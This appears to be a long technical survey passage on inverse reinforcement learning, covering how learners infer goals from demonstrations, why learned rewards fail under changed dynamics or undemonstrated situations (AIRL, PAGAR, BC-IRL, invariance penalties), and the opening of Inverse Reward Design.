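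Huang and colleagues tested the method on 96 videos of 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen. In each task, an object initially blocked one of the steps, but only some of the assigned goals specified a new place for that object. An inferred goal counted as a success if it matched the assigned goal exactly.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame is the goal | 0% |
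| Every completed action is intentional | 24% |
| Earlier graphical model, trained on other tasks | 26% |
| The new method without the "out of the way" explanation | 29% |
| The full method | 47% |

The comparison with the reduced version is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the second explanation for a movement, which adds 18 percentage points. The researchers also gave one inferred goal to a robot arm in a real kitchen. The demonstrator had moved a sugar box, but the robot didn't move it because the box was already out of the way.

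Even so, the full method got at least one detail wrong in more than half of the goals. It also relied on a fixed list of possible subgoals and on demonstrators who were trying to make their intentions clear. The trained baselines learned from fewer than 50 videos, so beating them in 2019 is weak evidence of how the method would compare with present-day video models.

### A reward that fits the data and fails the task

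Motion reasoning needs a specific alternative explanation for each action. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) look for behaviour that is safe to adopt without knowing which features were incidental. They define a task as a ranking of policies and a set of acceptable policies, each ranked at least as high as every unacceptable one. A reward function is *aligned* with the task if every unacceptable policy earns less than the worst acceptable one. Standard IRL optimises the reward function that best fits the demonstrations, but that function may not be aligned.

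The office example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the worker's usual route is now slightly longer than the direct one, and the learner has two candidate reward functions. The table gives the total reward of three policies under each function.

| Policy | Reward for quick delivery | Reward for being near the printer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the coffee past the printer, as demonstrated | 9 | 9.5 |
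| Deliver the coffee directly | 10 | 0 |
| Circle the printer all day | 0 | 10 |

The worker's behaviour scores 1 below the best possible if she wants quick delivery, but only 0.5 below if she wants to be near the printer. The printer reward therefore fits her behaviour better. A learner that optimises that reward circles the printer and never delivers the coffee.

Zhou and Li instead keep a set R of all reward functions under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as possible. They then choose the policy π whose worst shortfall, or *regret*, across the set is smallest:

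min over π of max over r in R of [ max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π) ].

U_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under r. In the table, the worst-case regret is 10 for both delivering directly and circling the printer, and 1 for the demonstrated route. The learner therefore takes the route past the printer to deliver the coffee.

Real tasks have too many policies and reward functions to list in a table, so Zhou and Li's system, PAGAR, searches them with neural networks. It trains a *protagonist* policy, which the robot will eventually use, and an *antagonist* policy, which approximates the best behaviour under the current reward function. PAGAR then searches the candidate set for a reward function on which the protagonist performs far worse than the antagonist, trains both policies on it, and repeats.

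Because of this caution, the coffee in the office example arrives by the longer route, and the learner still doesn't know whether the printer matters. Zhou and Li acknowledge that their method avoids the ambiguity without resolving it. Their guarantees also hold only if the candidate set includes aligned reward functions and some policy does reasonably well under every candidate. They suggest adjusting the size of the set based on the results, which assumes that someone can recognise an acceptable result.

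The experiments used simulated mazes in which objects change position every episode and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. The main comparison was with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's and rewards the learner for actions the network can't tell apart from the expert's. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR reached high scores after less training than GAIL and a variant called VAIL. It kept its advantage over VAIL with a single demonstration. It also outperformed the baselines when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent had to learn in others with more walls or a different layout.

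The gains varied more in simulated walking and running, where the agent learned from recorded data without exploring. Adding PAGAR to an existing method, RECOIL, raised the average score from 113 to 121 for a four-legged "ant" and left a two-legged walker at 108. A running "cheetah" improved from 81 to 93, but its baseline score varied so widely over four runs that the gain is hard to judge. These scores support the idea that hedging across candidate rewards makes policies more reliable. They are weaker evidence about misread intentions, because the demonstrations in these tests had no incidental feature planted in them to see whether the learner would pursue it.

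### One goal or several?

Demonstrations from many people create a risk of the opposite error. If some office workers pass the printer and others pass the windows, all on the way to the same desk, a learner that looks for two goals may treat passing the printer and passing the windows as separate goals. If half of them take coffee to the desk and half to the meeting room, a learner that looks for one goal has to assign high reward to both destinations. It then predicts that someone who has almost reached the meeting room would be content with the desk. Much of imitation learning doesn't involve choosing how many goals to look for, because traditional methods produce a single efficient policy from everybody's demonstrations, as *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) points out.

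*Multi-intention IRL* infers several reward functions from a mixed set of demonstrations, usually without labels showing which belong together. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) traces the approach to work by Babes and colleagues in 2011. Their method starts with a guess at each group's reward function and estimates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group. It then uses these probabilities to improve the reward functions, and repeats the last two steps.

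Sorting demonstrations is harder when people with different goals behave the same way for part of a task. Bighashdel and colleagues give the example of drivers who take the same road towards three destinations and can't be told apart before the first exit. InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL that learns a separate policy for each inferred intention, gives these shared stretches a lower reward even when it imitates them perfectly. Bighashdel and colleagues built a clustering method to avoid this penalty. The method did better than earlier ones on four simulated robot tasks and a synthetic driving task, especially when the demonstrations were hard to separate.

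The learner also has to work out how many goals there are. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, 2026) reports that methods based on deep generative models need to know the true number in advance. Mone's system, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations by how similar the behaviour is, then learns a reward function for each group. Without being given the number of goals, it grouped demonstrations and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, which needs that number. But people can pursue the same goal in different ways. If the workers who pass the printer and those who pass the windows form separate groups, each group gets its own reward function, and the learner again has two goals for one task.

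Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, allow people to share a goal and differ in style. Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, summarise the method, which splits the reward function for each style i into two parts:

R_i(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + R_style,i(s, a).

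Training penalises the square of the style part, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into the task part. In the office example, delivering the coffee goes into R_task, while the printer and the windows go into the separate style rewards. The split works only if people's habits differ. If everyone walks past the printer, it ends up in R_task too. Bighashdel and colleagues class this method as one that needs labelled demonstrations.

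Sreeramdass and colleagues use a similar split to produce variations that nobody demonstrated. For example, they want a robot to learn to run at 2 or 4 metres per second from demonstrations at 1 and 3. Their system, Guided Strategy Discovery, learns a measure of which states and actions matter for the task across all demonstrators, plus a small correction for each style. It then encourages new variations only where the shared measure is high. In a simple maze, earlier methods that encouraged variety produced paths that strayed from the goal, while the new system's paths varied in the middle and ended closer to it.

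They tested it on three simulated tasks with scripted experts: a robot running at various speeds, an arm placing an object at various spots, and a car overtaking at various distances. They divided each task's range of variation into five intervals and left two out of the demonstrations for testing. The system's average error in reproducing the missing intervals was 18.3 per cent lower than the next best method's when those intervals lay between demonstrated ones, and 24.6 per cent lower when they lay at the ends of the range. For the running robot, however, the methods differed little at intermediate speeds. In simulated table tennis, with a human expert's strokes as demonstrations, the system hit more balls successfully and with a wider range of heights than the alternatives. Each scripted task varied along only one dimension, and the system assumes that every demonstrator performs the task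 well.

Treating differences between demonstrations as style assumes that all the demonstrators are performing the same task. Sreeramdass and colleagues treat the spot where the arm puts the object as a matter of style, whereas Bighashdel and colleagues treat a driver's destination as the intention itself. In both cases, the recorded movements begin in the same way and end in different places. A robot may reasonably choose a place in between if the difference is only a matter of style, but if the demonstrators had different goals, doing so would mean leaving the coffee halfway between the desk and the meeting room, which achieves neither goal.

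## When the workings of the environment change

A learned reward can also fail when the person, the places and the goal stay the same and only the effects of the actions change. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned reward fail badly, but their proof relies on contrived rewards that a learner might never choose. However, a common type of IRL algorithm learns a fragile reward without any contrivance, as in the example of a trolley with two buttons.

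The trolley stands at a junction, A. The right button sends it to a goods shed, G, and the left button sends it to an empty siding, X. The reward is 10 for being in G and 0 for being in X, and the trip ends at either place. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pressing left is worth 0, so the operator presses right.

Suppose a learner infers a version of this reward altered by potential shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and the potentials happen to be the optimal values of the states: 9 for A, 10 for G and 0 for X. The rewards for the two buttons are then

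R′(A, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

R′(A, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9.

The reward for being in G becomes 10 − 10 = 0. The learned reward function now gives no reward for the goods shed, only a penalty for the left button. It still produces the right plan on this trolley.

An electrician then rewires the trolley and swaps the two buttons.

| | Right button | Left button |
|---|---|---|
| Destination before the swap | G | X |
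| True value before the swap | 9 | 0 |
| Destination after the swap | X | G |
| True value after the swap | 0 | 9 |
| Learned reward, before and after | 0 | −9 |

A planner that uses the learned reward still presses right. The trolley goes to the siding, and the true return is 0 instead of 9. If the learner had attached the reward of 10 to G itself, the planner would have pressed the left button, because that button now leads to G.

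The plan goes wrong because the learner recorded the value of each destination as a property of the button that used to lead to it. Shaping alone doesn't cause this failure. A learner could instead store the shaping terms by destination, as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and recompute them after the swap. The trip to G would still have a reward of 0 and the trip to X a reward of −9, whichever buttons led there, so the planner would press left.

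### Why learned rewards absorb the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this failure and proposed a remedy. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a classifying network, or *discriminator*, as GAIL does. In its simplest form, AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

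D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator adjusts f to separate those actions from the expert's, and the learner improves its policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D). This reward simplifies to f − log π, which is f plus an entropy bonus, so f serves as the reward function in the maximum-entropy model.

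If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't tell the two sets of actions apart and D is one half everywhere. In GAIL that leaves nothing to reuse, because a discriminator that returns one half for every action doesn't favour any of them. In AIRL it means that exp(f) equals the expert's policy, so

f(s, a) = log π(a | s).

Cao and colleagues obtained this reward by setting all state values to zero. It equals the action's *advantage*, which is the action's soft Q-value minus the state's soft value. For the trolley with an entropy weight of 1, the reward is −0.0001 for the right button and −9.0001 for the left. The simplest form of AIRL would therefore learn almost exactly the fragile reward in the example.

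As long as the right button always leads to G, a reward for pressing it and a reward for being in G explain the operator's choices equally well, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the better one. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily *entangled* reward, because it scores each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

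Fu and colleagues want a learned reward r′ that is *disentangled* from the true reward r with respect to a set of dynamics, meaning that both rewards give the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. They prove two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state. First, a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and produces the right behaviour in one suitable environment. Second, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

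The first proof writes the learned reward as r′(s) = r(s) + φ(s). If both rewards produce the same behaviour, there must be potentials F for which

φ(s) = γF(s′) − F(s)

for every state s′ that an action can lead to from s. The left-hand side is the same for all of those actions, so all the states they lead to must have the same potential. On the trolley, G and X must therefore have equal potentials. This rules out the potentials of 10 and 0 that moved the value of the shed onto the buttons. If enough states are connected in this way, the potential is the same everywhere and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

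Fu and colleagues define "enough" exactly with the *decomposability condition*, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃.

A patrol robot that alternates between a hall and one of two rooms fails this condition, because no state can lead both to the hall and to a room. Suppose being in the first room is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Adding 1.8 to the hall's reward and subtracting 2 from each room's doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because each 1.8 is followed by a −2, which the discount reduces to −1.8. The altered reward still depends only on the state, with 1.8 for the hall, −1 for the first room and −2 for the second, and it fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. If a software update then lets the robot stay where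 it is, it will stay in the first room under the true reward but in the hall under the altered one.

The first theorem also needs a condition that its statement leaves out. The step from equal averages to equal potentials works if each action has one certain outcome, but it can fail if outcomes are random. For example, if every action leads to a state drawn at random from all the states, the states are all linked, but the demonstrator behaves the same way whatever each state is worth, so any state-only reward fits. A third theorem in the paper, about AIRL itself, does assume that each action has one certain outcome.

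For the second theorem, Fu and colleagues use an endless version of the trolley. An agent goes from a start to one of two places, earns +1 at the first or −1 at the second, and returns. A learner that assigns these rewards to the two outgoing actions gets the behaviour right until someone swaps where the actions lead, and then the agent loses 1 every round. This shows that the reward can't depend on the action. Read literally, the theorem also excludes rewards that depend on the next state, which is too strict, because the shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives the same best policy as r(s) under all dynamics.

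AIRL applies these ideas by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The learner keeps g as the reward, while h captures the shaping and keeps it out of g. The function g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal state values plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of every action is certain, the decomposability condition holds and training succeeds completely. In the trolley example, g would be 10 in G and 0 elsewhere, and h would be 9, 10 and 0 for A, G and X. Together they give 0 for the trip to G and −9 for the trip to X, the values needed to explain the operator's behaviour. After the rewiring, the planner uses only g.

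### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. In each experiment they trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the learner, and let the learner infer one from the expert's behaviour. They then changed the dynamics, trained a new policy on the inferred reward, and scored that policy with the true reward.

The first experiment used random problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered it, and the resulting policy was optimal under a new set of random transitions. When the reward could depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than random choice. These problems involve chance, but the gap in the first theorem is unlikely to affect them.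 In each of the 16 states, all four actions must lead to the same average potential, which gives 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials. With randomly drawn probabilities, these equations almost always force the potentials to be equal.

In the second experiment, a point moved through a small maze towards a target. A wall forced it to go round on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. The third used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020) explains in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move than the others.

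The table gives the average true score over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL has no reward to transfer, so Fu and colleagues reused its trained policy.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
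| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward may depend on the action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The trolley's failure recurred in the maze, a larger environment. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the point to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one.

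The state-only reward got the disabled ant robot moving. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways, which the disabled one can't do. But its score was only 41 per cent of what the same training method achieved with the true reward. We can't tell from the score whether the inferred reward describes the wrong goal or the right one in a form that is hard to learn from.

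The two GAN-GCL rows show that restricting the reward to states isn't enough for it to transfer. GAN-GCL performed poorly even on the original tasks, so it had learned little that could transfer.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the ant result. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, wrote their own version of AIRL and tuned it at length. On four standard movement tasks with unchanged dynamics, it never reached more than 19 per cent of the expert's score. They also ran AIRL on the disabled ant but "couldn't match the performance reported" by Fu and colleagues, so they reprinted the original 130.3 in their comparison. (Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, is Fu and colleagues' maze score. The ant score was −58.8.)

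Their other results support the broader idea, since state-only rewards made the disabled ant move in their laboratory too, even though AIRL did not reproduce its original score there. Their own method, f-IRL, learns a state-only reward under which a newly trained policy would visit the same states as the expert. It scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and maximum-entropy IRL with a state-only reward scored 145.5.

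Arnob's version of AIRL solved the maze, though results varied widely between runs, and failed on the ant. Arnob suspected that the particular leg lengths had favoured the original method and did not conclude that transfer was impossible. A policy that Arnob trained directly on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant, more than three times the 315.5 in Fu and colleagues' table. Scores from separate set-ups are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that the disabled ant could do far better than it did with any of the inferred rewards.

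One likely cause of the failures is the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns only from the current policy's actions. Arnob switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older data, as did Ni and colleagues. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a close relative of TRPO. Rewards that AIRL learned with PPO transferred well, even when SAC trained the new policy, but rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that rewards learned with PPO transferred consistently well in the maze and on the ant, across five random seeds and several points late in training.

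It makes sense that the training algorithm matters, because the theorems describe only the result of perfect training. Fu and colleagues note that when a reward and a policy are trained in alternation, the reward tends to fit the latest version of the policy and lose the signal it gave to earlier versions. A new policy performs poorly at first, so it needs useful rewards for behaviour that the discriminator is no longer trained on. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

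*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) infers rewards from Arctic shipping routes, freezes them and uses them to train new policies from scratch to reach destinations held back from the data. The policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached them about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a nonlinear AIRL reward and 9 per cent for random movement. The paper concludes that reliable transfer depends more on the form of the reward and on stable training than on modelling hidden differences between voyages. A policy trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator reached the destinations 62 per cent of the time, although in theory the discriminator should be useless as a reward. It may still have helped because real training stops before the discriminator becomes completely uninformative. This test changed the destinations but not the dynamics, so it is weaker evidence about the trolley's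 problem than the maze is.

### Two sources of error in the new environment

A plan can fail in a new environment even if the inferred reward is right, because the planner may be wrong about what actions do there. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) mathematically separate errors about the reward from errors about what actions do. Their learner has expert demonstrations from a *source* environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from a *target* environment. The reward is the same in both, but the dynamics, discount factor and weight on entropy may differ.

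The rewired trolley illustrates the two errors. Pressing left is really worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the learner assigns G a reward of 8, it estimates 7.2. If it has the right reward but a model in which the left button reaches G only 80 per cent of the time and X otherwise, it also estimates 7.2. Each mistake alone lowers the estimate by 1.8. With both, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.76, which is 3.24 too low. The two separate errors add up to 3.6, which is 0.36 more than the combined error because the mistakes interact.

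Hao and colleagues derive the general version for small errors. In simplified form, it is

(I − γP)(q̂ − q) ≈ e_source + e_fit + e_target.

Here q lists the true action values in the target environment and q̂ lists the estimates. The factor (I − γP), where P contains the target's transition probabilities under its best policy, accounts for how errors build up over later steps. The term e_target comes from misjudging the target's dynamics. The other two terms describe the error in the learned reward, with e_source coming from misjudging the source's dynamics and e_fit from the learner not solving the source problem exactly. More recordings from the target environment reduce only e_target.

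The usual *modular* approach infers the reward first and then plans with it as if it were correct, so all three errors enter the plan. Hao and colleagues propose a *coupled* approach, which solves the source and target equations together. This removes e_fit to first order, but the two errors about dynamics remain. The coupled problem is also larger, so the coupled approach won't necessarily do better with limited data.

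They compared the approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They created the target environment by altering how patients responded. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the coupled approach reduced the average squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The decisions hardly improved, however, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

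A third method, which started from the modular solution and corrected it, also had a regret of 0.168. However, its squared error in the reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular approach. An inferred reward can therefore be further from the true one and still lead to slightly better decisions, because some errors don't affect the ranking of the actions.

Hao and colleagues' analysis assumes the ambiguity that misled the trolley learner has already been resolved. They allow rewards to depend on actions, but first fix the average reward in every state under a chosen *anchor policy*, which in the sepsis experiments is to give no treatment. This picks out one of the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, and the error formula measures the distance from that reward.

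If the rule is wrong, more data won't correct it. Suppose the anchor for the trolley sets the reward to 0 for pressing the left button and for being in G or X. The learner then has to assign a reward of 9 to pressing the right button to explain the operator's choices. Unlimited data would eliminate both sources of error, but the planner would still press the wrong button after the rewiring. An anchor that worked would have to specify that G is worth 10, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

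### When the goal concerns the action itself

A state-only reward also relies on the assumption that the demonstrator cares about where the actions lead and not about the actions themselves. Many goals don't fit this assumption. A nurse may want to avoid giving a painful injection even if the patient recovers equally well with or without it, and a negotiator may refuse to lie to get a deal.

Suppose the left button on a second operator's trolley gives her an electric shock, which she values at −9, and she doesn't care where the trolley goes. Her true reward is −9 for pressing left and 0 for everything else, the same function that distorted the first operator's goal. The two operators behave identically on the original trolley, including how often they slip. A learner restricted to state-only rewards infers that the second operator wants the trolley in G. If an electrician then swaps the destinations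 but leaves the faulty button alone, the learner recommends pressing left to send the trolley to G, and she gets a shock.

The restriction that lets the learner infer the first operator's goal correctly therefore makes it infer the second's incorrectly. The learner cannot tell which operator it is watching from behaviour on the original trolley alone, however much it observes. It could tell if it also observed her after the rewiring, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a way to choose such additional environments.

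A state-only reward can also reduce performance in the original environment. When Fu and colleagues tested imitation without changing the dynamics, AIRL scored 1,839.8 on a simulated running "cheetah" with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. On the healthy ant, the scores were 1,238.6 and 1,089.3. Arnob describes this as a trade-off between imitating well and transferring well. The trade-off may depend on the algorithm, though, since Arnob's version of AIRL imitated best with a state-only reward.

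An engineer could try to avoid the choice by making the last action part of the state. "In G after pressing right" and "in G after pressing left" then count as different states, and a state-only reward can penalise the shock. But on the original trolley, the operator reaches G only after pressing right and X only after pressing left. The rewired trolley produces the other two combinations, which never appear in the demonstrations.

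## When the learner meets situations nobody demonstrated

An inferred goal can also fail when every action has its usual effect but the agent faces a situation the demonstrator never did. Suppose a learner watches someone heat a house on days when it is 10 degrees outside, and the person always brings the house to about 20. The person may want the house at 20 degrees, or 10 degrees warmer than outdoors to keep the bills down. Both goals explain every adjustment. On a day when it is 0 degrees outside, a learner that inferred the first goal would heat the house to 20 degrees, while one that inferred the second would heat it to only 10.

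*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies systems that respond linearly to the controls and where the goal is a quadratic cost, such as the squared distance from a preferred temperature. It proves that all the goals that fit the data give the same action throughout the *affine hull* of the observed states, which is the line through two states, the plane through three, and so on. The heating records cover many indoor temperatures but only one outdoor temperature, so they lie on a line, and the two goals agree everywhere on it. Away from the line, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the distance from it. For example, the two preferred temperatures differ by 1 degree when it is 9 degrees outside and by 10 degrees when it is 0.

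Jin and colleagues prove that a single observation is enough to predict the person's action in every state if the learner already knows the quadratic part of the cost and is missing only the linear part. In the heating example, this assumption amounts to telling the learner that only the indoor temperature matters and letting it infer the preferred temperature. If the person instead wanted to stay 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, the learner would be just as certain of its predictions, but they would be wrong once the weather turned cold.

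In messier problems too, the prior, the list of features and the training objective determine what the learner infers about states where it has no data.

### Rewards that stick to the demonstrated paths

The training objective matters most when the reward is a neural network and nobody has chosen its features. Maximum-entropy IRL then looks for the network that minimises

−(average reward of the demonstrated paths) + log Z,

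where Z adds up exp(reward) over all possible paths. The first term falls when the reward rises along the demonstrated paths, and the second rises when the reward rises anywhere. A flexible network can satisfy both by giving high reward to the demonstrated states and uniformly low reward to all others.

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. The paths of the four demonstrations form an X. AIRL, the adversarial method from the moved-wall experiment, learned a reward that was high on the X and low everywhere else. This reward gives a point that starts between two arms of the X almost no indication of which way to go.

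Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy that it produces. In each round, the policy first explores and takes a learning step on the current reward. The algorithm then compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states:

L(ψ) = average of (π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)².

Here ψ stands for the reward's parameters and θ(ψ) for the policy's, which depend on ψ because the policy has just learned from that reward. The algorithm calculates how changing ψ would change the policy, then adjusts ψ so that a policy trained on the new reward would match the demonstrator better. Because the policy also explores places outside the demonstrations, the reward has to guide it from there too. On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from all sides.

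Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on the frozen rewards, from starting points that didn't overlap with the old ones. The average final squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and between 0.36 and 1.60 with three other maximum-entropy methods. The AIRL figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.78 over three runs. With three times as much training, the policy on AIRL's reward came within 0.08. AIRL's reward was therefore highest at roughly the right place but gave too little guidance on how to get there, which is a milder fault than being highest in the wrong place. In a version with an obstacle, BC-IRL scored 0.79 and exact maximum-entropy IRL 0.83. A hand-written reward for incremental progress towards the goal did better than BC-IRL's.

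The robot experiments are more convincing. A simulated arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets were inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, while in the tests they were drawn from larger cubes. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on BC-IRL's reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
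| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's old policy, reused | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's old policy, reused | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL's policy, reused | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The demonstrated region fills only about a twentieth of the largest cube. In that cube, AIRL's reward produced no better results than reusing AIRL's old policy, which removes the usual reason for inferring a reward. BC-IRL's reward still had a clear advantage, although its success rate varied by 16 percentage points between runs. On a three-fingered robot that learned from a single demonstration, BC-IRL's reward left roughly half as much error as AIRL's.

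BC-IRL handles undemonstrated situations better because its reward has to be useful for learning, but it checks the resulting behavior only against actions in demonstrated states. Two goals that lead to the same actions in those states get the same score, so the score would give no basis for choosing between the two heating goals.

### Features that accompany the goal

A learner can also confidently extend the reward to new situations using the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In training, people compare pairs of recordings in which the large box is always red and the small one always blue. They prefer the large box every time, but a reward for redness explains all their answers just as well as a reward for size would.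 When the robot later faces a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick up the small one. Demonstrations in which the arm always picks up the large red box would leave the same ambiguity as these comparisons.

Differences between demonstrators can help to rule out such features. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that all the experts share one goal and differ in their preferences about how to reach it. Ordinary IRL pools their demonstrations, which lets the reward absorb whatever is common in the pool. Their method keeps each expert's data separate and adds a penalty for expert e:

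D_e = ‖ f_e − f_model ‖².

Here f_e lists the average feature counts in that expert's demonstrations, and f_model lists the averages that the learned reward predicts. Then the network that computes the features adjusts them to reduce the penalty for every expert.

Suppose one office worker always carries coffee past the printer and another always carries it past the windows. The feature "passes the printer" averages 1 for the first worker and 0 for the second. A single model that predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both, which gives each a penalty of 0.25. The feature "reaches the desk" averages 1 for both workers and for the model, so it has no penalty. Training therefore favours features like "reaches the desk", which relate to the goal in the same way for everyone.

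Ovinnikov and colleagues had three groups of experts take different paths from one corner of a small grid to the opposite corner, with far more demonstrations of some paths than of others. Standard maximum-entropy IRL concentrated the reward on the demonstrated paths. With the penalty, the reward reflected the shared destination more evenly, which should help if an obstacle later blocks the most frequently demonstrated path.

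They also trained rewards for simulated walking and running robots, then changed the robots' physical properties and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The next table gives the true scores after a change in body mass, with AIRL as the underlying method. The middle column gives the scores for a common general-purpose remedy, which penalizes rewards that change abruptly.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
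|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Two-legged walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| One-legged hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty gave the best score on four of the five robots. However, smoothness alone accounts for most of the gain on the walker, the hopper and the cheetah, so a large part of the benefit comes from having any restraint on the network. The researchers chose the penalty strengths for each robot by how well the results scored, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown. The experiment shows better transfer to changed dynamics, but the demonstrations differed only because the researchers added random noise to the actions of trained policies, so it doesn't test whether the method would discard a consistent habit like passing the printer.

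Like Chen and colleagues' split between task and style, the method cannot detect a habit that all the experts share. It can also discard features that matter to the task if they vary between experts, and Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that invariant features tend to be overly conservative. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same principle to reward models that score language models' answers, where longer answers may be better without their length being the reason.

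### Rob and the lava

The invariance penalty needs data in which the misleading feature varies, and no such data exists for a feature that was absent from training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this case with a story about an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot called Rob.

Alice wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests Rob on grass and dirt, and it behaves as she intended. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise because Alice never thought about it. The shortest route to the target crosses the lava, so Rob drives in and is destroyed.

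In this story, Alice writes the reward function herself instead of demonstrating behaviour, and the mistake is to treat what she wrote as a complete statement of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward, which they call the *proxy*, as evidence of what she wants, just as IRL treats behaviour as evidence. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a given proxy the more she would truly approve of the behaviour it leads to in the training environment. The proxy is therefore evidence about the grass and dirt in that environment, but not about lava, which was absent from it.

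The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, w the weights that she meant and M the training environment. If f̃ lists the average feature counts when Rob follows w̃ in M, the assumption reads

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · f̃).

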